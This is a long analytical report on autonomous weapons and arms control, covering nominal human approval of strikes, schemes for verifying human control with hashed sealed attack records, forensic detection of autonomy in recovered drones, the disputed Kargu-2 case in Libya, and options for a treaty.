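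### No approval, or approval without judgment

Control can pass to machines in two ways. An army can use weapons that need nobody's approval, or it can require a person's approval but give them too little time or information to refuse. For the first, there are a few disputed reports from Ukraine. Drones that finish attacks on targets people have chosen are much more common. The evidence for the second is stronger. Officers in Gaza described their own reviews, and officials familiar with the Minab inquiry said staff relied on software for a check it did not make.

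Neither account proves that approval has generally become a formality. The 20-second reviews came from one army early in one war, and journalists have more reason to investigate a bombed school than a target that an analyst removed from a list. Commanders at Minab also made a human decision, though a bad one, when they overrode warnings. Still, the same pattern appears in armies that use different software, and it can occur with existing technology.

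Horowitz told Schneider in March, months before Bloomberg described the inquiry, that he worried less about a rogue swarm than about senior leaders who know little about AI but trust it to guide their decisions. He said the training, procedures and incentives that limit how much soldiers in the field trust a weapon may not apply to those leaders. He expects armed forces to be careful with autonomous weapons because commanders' lives depend on the weapons, though he is confident of this mainly for the United States.

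The reports on Minab support Horowitz's ranking but weaken his reason for it. A commander has good reason to reject a drone that might turn back and attack its own base, but an out-of-date entry in a target list endangers people far away, not the commander who approves it. The same is true of a drone that searches for trucks 200 kilometres behind the front, so self-preservation may not restrain the use of autonomous weapons as much as Horowitz expects.

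The two trends can also reinforce each other. UNIAN reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way to give each operator fewer decisions to make, and perhaps to let one person control many drones. That person would still mark every target, but with less time for each. A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not cover this arrangement, and would not have covered the Tomahawks that hit the school.

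## Verifying human control with sealed attack records

Another common objection to a treaty on weapons that select their own targets is that nobody could check whether states were obeying it. A drone that waits for a distant crew to order each attack can look exactly like one that attacks without an order, and the two may differ only in their software. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed that inspectors use records sealed at the time of each attack to check afterwards that a person had ordered it, instead of trying to establish what the drone is capable of.

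### Why inspecting the weapon fails

A treaty banning all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points for weapons under the wings, and Gubrud and Altmann note that most of these vehicles have no room for people. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, counts around 40 countries that own armed drones and around 30 that produce or develop them, and he does not expect them to give up these weapons soon. A realistic treaty would therefore allow remotely operated weapons and forbid autonomous ones, though the two may differ only in their control software.

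Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that an inspector who finds neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator can reasonably infer that a weapon works alone. Finding a radio link proves much less, because the weapon may be able to attack without it.

Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive for inspectors to read their weapons' software. Even well-documented code is hard to interpret, and a state could obscure or encrypt the part it wanted to hide. If inspectors overcame all this and found no program for autonomous attack, the owner could still load one as soon as they left.

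The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, concluded in 2021 that arms control for weapons with AI was "currently technically unverifiable". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission opposed a global ban and predicted that well-tested autonomous weapons would bring military and even humanitarian benefits. But it thought binding limits would probably require effective verification, and it urged the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop technology that could reassure other countries without revealing secrets.

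Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, still considered the verification problem unsolved in 2026. They compare it with a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Their warhead configurations differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could check that measurement against an objective standard. No instrument can provide a comparable measurement of what a drone's software will do.

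### Inspecting less of the software

In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) tries to make inspection workable by narrowing its scope. A drone's software consists of separate subsystems, such as navigation, sensors, fuel and weapon release. Inspectors would examine only weapon release and trace where its commands come from. The owner could keep the rest secret, and inspectors would assume it contains AI. A software checkpoint between the secret subsystems and weapon release would filter instructions. For example, it might let a navigation program pass on a target's coordinates but block an order to fire unless it came from a human operator.

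Inspectors would keep a hash of the code they had examined so that they could detect later changes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of characters. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the text, or write a second text that produces the same string. Inspectors who return a year later can hash the drone's code again and compare the results, so they don't need to keep a copy of the code.

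Mittelsteadt concedes that an inspection offers certainty only in the very short term, and that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up like this. A legitimate software repair also changes the hash, just as an illegal modification does, so inspectors would have to return after every update. The checkpoint can show only that an order to fire came from the control station, whose computer could have sent it without a human.

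Mittelsteadt also considers measuring the faint electromagnetic radiation that a processor gives off, which changes when the processor runs unfamiliar code. Researchers funded by DARPA detected malicious software this way more than 99 percent of the time. But he warns that power lines and jamming equipment could disturb the readings, which is a serious drawback for a drone built to fly through jamming.

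### One attack, from the order to the inquiry

Gubrud and Altmann changed what inspectors would have to verify by adding an obligation to their proposed ban on autonomous weapons. Each state would have to ensure that an accountable person selects the target and decides to attack every time one of its robotic weapons uses force. Inspectors could check this against records, and Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. The inspectors would see the records only later, because watching attacks live would be too intrusive and could give an enemy useful information. The difficulty is making sure that nobody changes the records in the meantime.

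Suppose a drone is watching a road while its crew sits in a control station 40 kilometres away. The operator and the commander, who may be the same person, carry physical keys with encrypted identity codes, and the weapon does not work without these keys. The operator selects a truck and, at 14:32:05, orders the drone to fire a missile.

The control station saves the video and other data the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a camera view of the console showing the operator's hands on the controls. The record covers the short period from just before the target is selected until just after the order to fire. The armed force keeps the record in a secure "black box".

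Next to it is a "glass box", named for the fact that anyone may know how its hardware and software work. It stores a hash of the record and the time of the order, but not the video. The hash and time together form a "use of force identifier".

The drone has its own black box and glass box. When the missile leaves the drone at 14:32:06, its glass box detects the launch, records the time and stores a hash of the drone's data. Immediately afterwards, the control station sends its identifier over the radio link, which the drone's glass box also stores. If inspectors find the identifier there, they know that this drone was in contact with this control station at the time of the attack.

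An international treaty organisation, like the one that inspects chemical weapons sites, registers the weapons and checks that their glass boxes are properly installed and working. During these checks, inspectors download the identifiers and hashes. Armed forces could also gather them on a national server, so that the organisation could collect them more often over a secure channel. At this point the organisation has codes and times but no video.

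Months later, probably within a year or so, the organisation asks for the record of the attack on the truck. It may have picked the attack at random or received a complaint. The armed force hands over the original data. The organisation hashes it and compares the result with the code it already has. If they match, nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, and inspectors can watch the video to see whether a person chose the truck.

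### What a bad record would reveal

If somebody has changed even one frame of the video, the new hash will not match the old one. The inspectors will then know that they do not have the original, but not what was changed. They can also check the time stamps. If the drone's glass box recorded the launch at 14:32:03, an order given at 14:32:05 cannot have caused it. A mismatched hash or a late order would justify an inquiry, but either could have an innocent explanation.

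| What inspectors find | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The hashes do not match | Somebody edited or replaced the record | Damage to the file |
| The drone fired before the order | The drone attacked by itself | A wrong clock |
| The drone has no identifier from the control station | No operator was in contact with it | Jamming just after the launch |
| The drone recorded a launch, but the control station has no record | Nobody ordered the attack | A broken recorder |
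| The state does not produce the record | The record is incriminating | An enemy strike on the control station |

The clocks would have to be very accurate, because only one second separates the order from the launch in the example. If the drone's clock ran two seconds slow, a lawful attack would look illegal, and if it ran two seconds fast, a launch one second before the order would appear to come one second after it. Gubrud and Altmann do not specify how closely the clocks must agree.

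Missing records are harder to deal with, because a state with more to hide has more reason to lose them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would deter a government from refusing outright. The rule would be harder to apply after a war in which the enemy had bombed control stations, because some records would really have been destroyed.

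A matching hash shows only that the record has not changed since the glass box sealed it. Somebody could have staged the scene beforehand. An army that can open the box or reset its clock could film an operator at a console, seal the recording with a false time and present it as the record of an attack that a drone made alone. The glass box therefore has to resist tampering during the months it spends with the army it is meant to check. The hash functions are less of a concern. Mittelsteadt notes that cryptographers have found weaknesses in some older ones, but he considers it immensely improbable that anyone could defeat the best. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study possible ways of cheating.

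### How many attacks to check

The organisation would not have to examine every attack. Gubrud suggested combining inquiries into suspicious events with a quota of random checks. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of a state's registered attacks broke the rule and that inspectors always recognise a violation when they see the record. The chance that 60 random checks all find nothing is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, so inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. That chance is almost the same whether the state registered 5,000 attacks or 500,000.

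A state that cheats less often is harder to catch. If 1 percent of attacks broke the rule, 60 checks would have only a 45 percent chance of finding a violation, and the organisation would need 299 checks to reach 95 percent. Inspectors may also fail to recognise a violation when they see one. If they miss half, 60 checks would have a 78 percent chance of exposing the state that cheats in 5 percent of its attacks.

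Faulty records can also make an honest state look as if it is cheating. If 1 percent of lawful attacks leave a bad record because of a wrong clock or a damaged file, sixty checks of a state that has never cheated would turn up at least one bad record 45 percent of the time. The organisation could wait until it had found three bad records before accusing anyone. It would then wrongly accuse the honest state about 2 percent of the time, but its chance of catching the state that cheats in 5 percent of its attacks would fall to about 70 percent.

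In the example of two rivals deciding whether to deploy autonomous weapons, a one-third chance of detection was enough to remove any gain from cheating, so even a 70 percent chance looks impressive. Gubrud thought the ability to investigate suspected attacks should be a sufficient deterrent. But the calculation covers only attacks in the register. A state could register every attack a person ordered and leave out those its drones made on their own, and no number of random checks would find a violation.

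### Attacks that nobody registers

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements along the same line. Inspectors have to check the activities that a state declares and make sure it is not hiding others. They write about data centres that run thousands of advanced chips for months, and find that many of the technologies for checking them have yet to be built or stress-tested. A hidden drone is harder to find than a hidden data centre, because its computer is small and uses little power. But some of the paper's other methods, namely whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, need no new technology and could work for weapons too. Gubrud and Altmann proposed something similar in 2013, calling for national laws that would make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them.

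Altmann would also have states tell one another what weapons they own. European states have exchanged such information under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document. They provide photographs of each type of weapon and, for battle tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Altmann would have states also report the size of remotely controlled weapons.

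He also wants states to accept inspections of their bases and observers at their military exercises. He would prefer the treaty organisation to do this work, although states could also inspect each other. Observers at an exercise can count people even though they cannot see software. If a unit with ten operators sends 200 drones against moving targets, its commander will have to explain who is choosing the targets.

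Observers might also notice a weapon under development. Gubrud and Altmann expected that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing while operating autonomously, which would be difficult to hide. This is plausible for a swarm built to attack warships, because testing it takes space and a lot of equipment. It is less plausible for small drones. If ten of them hunted Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024, as one developer claims, the test needed only a handful of people and a stretch of front line where explosions were common.

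A state could therefore keep some attacks out of the register without observers noticing. To find these attacks, inspectors would need evidence gathered without the attacker's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes examining downed drones, for example.

### What an order proves

Even a complete and accurate record proves only that somebody gave an order. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave it, since an identity key works for whoever has it. Proving that the person thought about the order is harder still. The Israeli officer who described himself as a "stamp of approval" could have produced a flawless record for every target.

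Such a record would still be useful because inspectors could see what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it. They would need a standard for judging this. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that when there is more than one possible target, the operator should have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to attack it. They also wanted the commander to have enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, automatic target recognition or preprocessed data. Without that information, the commander would have to hold fire.

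This last requirement is very strict, because even an air defence crew that sees an aircraft as a symbol on a radar screen relies on preprocessed data. So does an operator who accepts a target proposed by software, a practice that Gubrud and Altmann's treaty might otherwise allow. Governments could agree on a looser standard, but they still dispute what meaningful human control requires.

The record also begins too late to catch some failures. It starts just before the operator selects the target, but in Gaza and Minab, software and old data had already influenced the choice while staff were compiling target lists. If the scheme had covered the Tomahawks that hit the school, the records would have shown people firing at a site their commanders had approved.

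### Weapons that do not come back

The scheme works best for a drone that fires a missile and flies home. Loitering munitions and many smaller drones explode on their targets, which destroys the glass box. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station immediately, before it hits, and that the station then compute and store both hashes.

This preserves a record but loses much of the protection against forgery. If a drone returns, a cheat has to falsify two glass boxes so that they agree, but if it explodes, a single control station produces both halves of the evidence and inspectors have no second box to compare it with.

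Jamming is a further problem because drones with terminal guidance often lose their link shortly before they strike and cannot transmit their last seconds. The record might end with the operator marking a truck. It would look the same whether the drone hit the truck, the software lost the truck in smoke and steered into a bus, or the army had programmed the drone to find another target for itself once the link failed.

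Sealed records would be harder to keep for small drones used in large numbers. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, which is probably true for a large drone like the Reaper. For a small drone that flies once, a tamper-resistant box could add noticeably to the price. Kallenborn writes that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, and no organisation could register and regularly inspect that many. Inspectors could concentrate on the control stations, which armies reuse, but they would then depend even more on evidence from one side of the radio link.

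The scheme is weakest for these single-use drones, the weapons for which the question of human control is now most pressing in Ukraine. Altmann says that the rules for weapons that destroy themselves still have to be devised. He also wants researchers to study automatic defensive guns like the Phalanx, which his treaty would permit.

### Would armed forces take part?

Gubrud and Altmann assume that states would accept inspections and recording devices that revealed very little and did not cost too much. They write that anyone who broke into the treaty organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each identifier also includes a time, and the organisation has to know which glass box it came from. An enemy who obtained these records could work out how many attacks each unit carried out and when. The information would lose most of its value after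 a few months, so it would be safer to collect identifiers infrequently than to download them every day.

The original records are more sensitive because they show what an army's sensors can see and how its crews work. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal only selected details, but inspectors can check a single hash only against the complete record. A state could show the operator's commands without the video only if the control station had hashed the two separately at the time of the attack. Separate hashing is simple, but engineers would have to build it in from the start.

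The delay that protects military secrets also weakens the scheme. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, as saying that verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the cheater its benefit. A state that switches its drones to autonomous attack and wins a decisive battle within two weeks will have benefited long before anyone asks for a record. Records would also come too late in the crisis that Altmann and Sauer fear most, in which two swarms react to each other within seconds. Sealed records would do more to discourage routine autonomous attacks during a long war than to prevent a sudden switch at the beginning of one.

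Recent history gives little reason to expect states to volunteer for inspections. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the US-Russian nuclear treaty New START, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept inspectors when they trust each other to some degree and both feel highly vulnerable. Some treaties work without verification, but a US president would probably struggle to get this one through the Senate without it, because ratification requires a two-thirds majority.

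Good verification might not persuade the Senate either. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, after a debate in which verifiability was a major issue. At the government's request, the US National Academies then studied the technical questions and published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Altmann, who recounts this history, says governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control.

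Nobody appears to have tested the scheme in the field. Gubrud and Altmann called it a "conceptual sketch" in 2013, and a year later Gubrud noted that it had not received wide recognition. *Verifying LAWS Regulation*, a 2019 overview by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), set out problems and possible solutions for policymakers but did not aim to present a verification regime. In 2024 Altmann was still asking engineers to develop glass boxes and test them in simulations. He hoped that governments would later test the hardware together, as Britain and Norway have done with methods for verifying nuclear disarmament. By his account, the necessary software is already in widespread use. If he is right, the lack of progress since 2013 is probably due more to a lack of interest than to technical obstacles.

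Armed forces could adopt part of the scheme without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could store the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. A state could then answer false accusations. In the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya, for example, a sealed record could have shown what the operator, if there was one, saw and ordered.

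## Detecting autonomy from wreckage and battlefield behaviour

Nobody has published a record of what the Kargu-2's operators saw and ordered, and a state with something to hide could withhold one. Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, therefore wants investigators to look for evidence that the attacker does not control, namely how drones behave during an attack and the wreckage they leave.

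Arms control inspectors usually try to detect weapons while someone is making or buying them. This works for nuclear weapons, which require conspicuous equipment. But Kallenborn points out that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves. He proposes that investigators determine whether an army used autonomy in combat, and that other governments impose sanctions if it did. His essay derives from *Sherlock Drone*, a RUSI Journal article by Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta on drone forensics, the examination of recovered drones for evidence, which police and armed forces also use for other purposes.

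### Behaviour during an attack

A remote drone operator has to see the target on a screen, decide and send a command. Altmann estimates that this involves seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of thought, whereas software can react within a fraction of a second. If investigators' cameras record a drone turning towards a truck 0.2 seconds after the truck leaves a tunnel, a remote operator is very unlikely to have ordered that turn. But the operator may have marked the truck before it entered the tunnel and left the software to find it again, or the drone may have been dodging a shot. Investigators also need to know when the drone could first see the truck, so their own sensors have to cover the right stretch of road.

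An army could defeat this test by programming its drones to wait a few seconds before attacking. The delay would sacrifice much of the speed that made autonomy attractive, so the test works best for detecting the very fast weapons whose use in a crisis worries Altmann most. A slow reaction does not prove that a human was in control, because an autonomous drone may circle for an hour before it attacks.

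The number of drones is another clue. Kallenborn doubts that people could control or coordinate hundreds at once, and Altmann suggests counting the groups that move independently. If 300 drones split into 60 groups and each group chases a different vehicle, the attacker would need about 60 operators to control them, even if one person could direct a whole group.

Drones that appear autonomous may just be following pre-programmed routes. Hundreds of them can fly to separate satellite-navigation coordinates without any of them choosing a target, and Kallenborn notes that arms controllers have not been particularly concerned about this. He suggests watching how the drones respond to events. If a truck drives away, a drone on a fixed route still flies to where the truck was, while a drone that follows the truck is responding to what its sensors detect. Even following the truck doesn't prove that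 the drone chose it, since a person may have assigned the target. Investigators also rarely know how many operators the other side has.

### Parts, logs and images

If a recovered drone cannot receive remote input, Kallenborn considers this strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He considers the lack of a chip designed for AI strong evidence that it could not have done so. Finding an AI chip is much less informative, because a remotely operated drone may use one for terminal guidance or to process data.

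A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose investigators initially consider it equally likely that a drone chose its own target and that a person commanded it. If 95 percent of autonomous drones and 60 percent of remotely operated ones carry an AI chip, finding a chip raises the probability of autonomy from 50 to only 61 percent, but finding none lowers it to 11 percent. Now suppose that 20 percent of autonomous drones have no receiver, and that 0.5 percent of remotely operated drones appear to have no receiver because an explosion destroyed it. Finding no receiver then raises the probability of autonomy from 50 to 98 percent, while finding one lowers it only to 45 percent.

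But the 98 percent is misleading because it leaves out drones that fly to fixed coordinates. A person chooses the target for these drones, but they may have no receiver either. If they are as common as the other two kinds combined, and half of them lack a receiver, the probability that a drone without a receiver chose its own target is only about 17 percent. A missing receiver shows that the drone flew alone only if investigators can rule out control through a fibre-optic cable. To show that it chose its own target, they would still have to find a camera or other sensor and a program that could recognise targets.

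The chip test can also miss autonomous weapons. The Harpy, which looks for radar signals, dates from the 1980s, long before AI chips existed. A missing chip is good evidence that a drone could not recognise people or vehicles in video, but the drone might still have been able to find targets by other means.

Flight logs, images and video could reveal more than the drone's parts. Investigators can put the events in order if the drone's memory shows when the camera first captured the truck, when the last command arrived and when the dive began. A command that marks the truck before the dive nearly rules out an autonomous attack, though the operator may have approved the software's suggestion without thinking. If no command arrived after the truck came into view, the software probably chose it. But if the log lacks commands only for the last ten seconds, jamming may have cut the link and left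 terminal guidance to finish the attack, so investigators need the minutes before as well.

Reading a drone's memory is hard even with consumer models. Parmar and Chaudhary (2026), in *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations*, tested their method on a DJI Mavic 3 Classic. The obstacles they list are proprietary data formats, encryption and volatile storage, which loses its contents when the power goes. Military drones are harder still, because analysts lack the reference data they may have for commercial models. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, advises investigators to examine the remote controller and the mobile device as well as the drone. In a war, however, the controller usually stays with the attacker. *Drone Forensics* also warns that home-built and modified drones are harder to analyse.

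### Orders and doctrine

Kallenborn also wants to use evidence from outside the drone. A state might intercept an order to launch an autonomous attack, or a discussion of plans for one. An order that names the time and place would be powerful evidence if investigators could match it to an attack. But commanders discuss plans they never carry out, and "autonomous" may refer only to navigation. The state that intercepted the message may also refuse to publish it, because doing so would reveal how it intercepts communications.

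Published policies, laws and training show whether an accusation is plausible. An army that trains crews to supervise autonomous attacks is more likely to have used autonomous weapons than one without such training, but it may never have done so. Kallenborn acknowledges that this evidence is useful only if governments are open about what they do, and a secretive government can publish a reassuring policy and ignore it.

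| Evidence | What it indicates | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction too fast for a person | Suggests autonomy | Operator marked the target earlier, or the drone was evading fire |
| More independent groups than operators could direct | Suggests autonomy | Pre-programmed routes, or more operators than investigators knew of |
| No command after the target came into view | Strongly suggests autonomy | Incomplete log, or an attack on fixed coordinates |
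| No receiver | Nearly rules out radio control | Fixed coordinates, a cable or blast damage |
| Intercepted order | Suggests autonomy | Abandoned plan, or autonomous navigation only |
| Doctrine that allows autonomous attack | Makes autonomy plausible | Army never used the permission |
| No AI chip | Nearly rules out recognition of targets in video | Blast destroyed the chip |
| Command to attack the target | Nearly rules out an autonomous attack | Operator approved a suggestion without checking |

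### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The most famous accusation of autonomous attack comes from Libya, where Khalifa Haftar's forces had been attacking Tripoli since April 2019. Turkey supported the Tripoli government with weapons and advisers despite a UN arms embargo. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive, and Haftar's forces were soon in retreat. The accusation takes up two sentences of the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page UN document on the conflict and the embargo.

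The experts wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. They said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to their operator, which they called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

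Many people read more into this passage than it supports. The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone hit the convoys, and the Tripoli forces also had larger armed drones. The second sentence describes how the weapons were programmed. It doesn't establish that an operator was out of contact during any particular attack, or that the software selected anyone. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya did not write that an autonomous attack had killed a person. Its next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the sentence appears to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. A Verge article, reprinted as teaching material in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attributes these casualties to Haftar's forces as a whole.

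The Observer's *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya* mentions "swarm attacks", which are not in the experts' account of the fighting. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* states that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote is attached to the sentence after the claim, about the jamming of Haftar's drones.

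The experts cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, social media commentary and their own continuing analysis for their account as a whole. They did not mention any examination of a drone's electronics. They said they relied on corroborated evidence and kept to the highest achievable standard of proof, although the pandemic restricted their travel. But they were investigating who had broken the embargo, so they needed to establish that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2, not which mode its operators had used. They dated their identification of that transfer to 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, and gave no date for any attack by a Kargu-2.

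Specialists disagreed about how to interpret the passage. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, of the war studies department at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. He also noted that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is safer because, although "programmed" does imply more than an advertised feature, the experts gave no evidence from a specific attack to support it.

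### What the Turkish side denied

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the state-owned company that makes the drone, denied any autonomous attacks in Libya. STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, insisted on "a manual operator pressing a button", according to The EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, accepted that Turkey could field the technology but denied having used it. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that Turkish forces engage only targets they can identify with complete certainty, and that people also control the flight to the target.

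Turkish military sources gave a slightly different account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times and said that it flew to the target area autonomously, then operators on the ground decided whether to strike. According to both accounts, software did not choose the targets, but the accounts differ on who controlled the flight. The difference may come from loose wording and doesn't prove that either denial is false, but it shows why investigators would want a log from the drone as well as statements from its owners.

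### The evidence that would have settled it

Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that remnants of a Kargu-2 had been found in Libya. Checking them for missing parts would not have shown whether the drone had attacked autonomously. The Kargu-2 has a manual mode, so it needs a receiver, and STM advertises machine learning on board, so it presumably has a processor that can run it. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is used manually or autonomously.

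The drones' behaviour would not have shown whether they were operating autonomously either. STM says up to 20 of them can work together, but 20 soldiers can also fly 20 drones.

Investigators would have needed the memory of a drone that had dived at a vehicle or a person and failed to explode, with a record of the drone's mode, the commands it had received and the video of its approach. If the drone was in autonomous mode and had received no command since before the target came into view, the Turkish denials would have been false for that attack. If an operator had marked the target and ordered the dive, the denials would have been true for that attack, though perhaps not for others. The operator's control unit could have provided the same information if nobody had altered it.

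A recording of radio signals in the area would have helped less. Silence on the control channel would have suggested that the drone was operating without human control, but a working link would not have shown that anyone used it to choose the target.

A drone that crashed on the way to its target would also have been poor evidence. Its settings might show that the crew had switched on the autonomous mode, but not what the software would have attacked. A successful attack destroys the drone, so investigators are most likely to recover drones that did not complete an attack, which reveal the least about how attacks end.

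### How far an accusation could go

Self-destruct devices make autonomy harder to detect because they can destroy the memory of drones that miss or crash. Encryption can leave investigators with an intact memory they cannot read. Suppose an army uses autonomous mode for 5 percent of its drones, and investigators recover readable memories from 20 drones, chosen effectively at random. They have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one drone that was used in autonomous mode. If encryption leaves only five memories readable, the chance falls to 23 percent. If the army fits self-destruct devices only to the drones it sends out in autonomous mode, and the devices always work, the chance is zero.

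Investigators cannot treat either precaution as a sign of guilt, because every army has good reason to keep its technology from the enemy. A failure to find evidence also does not show that a state is innocent.

The people who recover a drone are often enemies of the state that sent it, and they might alter the log or remove the receiver. Kallenborn's essay does not address this problem. Examiners from several neutral countries could inspect the drone, but someone else would have handled it first. Encryption can help, because a finder without the key would struggle to forge a convincing log. The accused state could later supply the key to clear itself. If it refused, investigators would have reason to suspect it but no proof.

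Fast reactions, large numbers of drones and doctrine that suggests autonomy are enough to justify questions. Altmann would use the speed and the numbers as grounds for demanding the sealed record of an attack, which is a better use for them than a public accusation. A readable log from an authenticated drone could justify accusing a state by name and imposing sanctions if an intercepted order or similar logs from other drones supported it. This evidence would still not establish whether senior commanders had approved the attack or a crew had switched modes without permission.

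Accusers must also show that someone broke a rule. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate about whether a machine had killed someone without supervision missed the important legal questions. In his view, existing law allows a commander to use such a weapon where no civilians are present, if it can also spare people who are wounded or surrendering. A log showing that the drone attacked autonomously in Libya would therefore not have been enough to prove a war crime. Investigators would also have had to establish whom the drone hit, and whether its software could recognise a retreating soldier who had dropped his rifle.

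## Whether autonomous weapons can be constrained

Even a perfect log from Libya would have helped an accuser only if they could name a rule that the attack broke. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need their own rule, and people who want one disagree about what it should forbid. Blanchard and a colleague found that officials weigh many more options than the choice between a treaty and nothing that diplomats often present. Officials ask how strict the rules should be, whether to cover security as well as harm to civilians, and whether to start with a political declaration. Some fear that a modest first step would prevent a serious one later, while others would accept whatever they can get.

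### Is existing law enough?

The United States holds that existing humanitarian law is enough. Sauer wrote in 2021 that the country was determined to explore uses of autonomy that comply with that law. Russia argued in 2019 that states could deal with any concerns by faithfully applying existing rules. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a new ban might do little more than outlaw a machine that tells civilians from combatants better than a soldier does. Such a machine would feel no fear and would not need to shoot first to save itself.

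But states have often added specific rules to general ones. Humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause needless suffering when states agreed in 1980 to ban weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past weapons limits, explain that "unnecessary suffering" is a subjective standard, while a specific ban lets each government know what the others expect of it. The American position also does not answer the security argument, since a swarm that obeys humanitarian law could still start a war by accident.

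### What a new rule should forbid

Gubrud would ban autonomous weapons broadly and list the exceptions. If states insisted on keeping some missiles that hunt for their own targets, Gubrud would cap their numbers and capabilities. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller bomblets) already combine a broad ban with exceptions. Members of both promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances", but the treaties' definitions exclude some weapons from the ban. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters did this deliberately, because a total prohibition stigmatises a weapon more than a qualified one.

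The drafters of the cluster munitions treaty, a humanitarian agreement, treated a weapon's ability to find a target as a safeguard. States may keep a weapon with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself, and can "detect and engage a single target object". Australia made sure that the treaty would not prohibit an artillery shell it owned, which releases two anti-tank submunitions. Once fired, such a shell finds its tank without further human help, so it would be autonomous by Gubrud's definition.

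Scharre and Lamberth doubt that long lists of exceptions would work for weapons still in development. The drafters of the mine and cluster munition treaties knew the weapons they were describing. In 1899, by contrast, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and Germany got around the ban in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise drafters of early bans to focus on what a weapon is meant to do and leave out technical details. Gubrud objects to this kind of wording in the Pentagon's directive, and he has the better case here because the purpose of an autonomous weapon is harder to infer from its effects. A soldier's permanent blindness is some evidence that a laser was meant to blind, but the sinking of a ship by a missile provides no comparable evidence of whether a person or the missile chose the target.

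Altmann's main concern is getting a ban before the weapons spread, and in 2024 he warned that the chance might pass within a few years. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, because a weapon that is not yet in service has fewer advocates inside the armed forces. But they add that a government may refuse an early ban because it does not yet know how useful the weapon will be.

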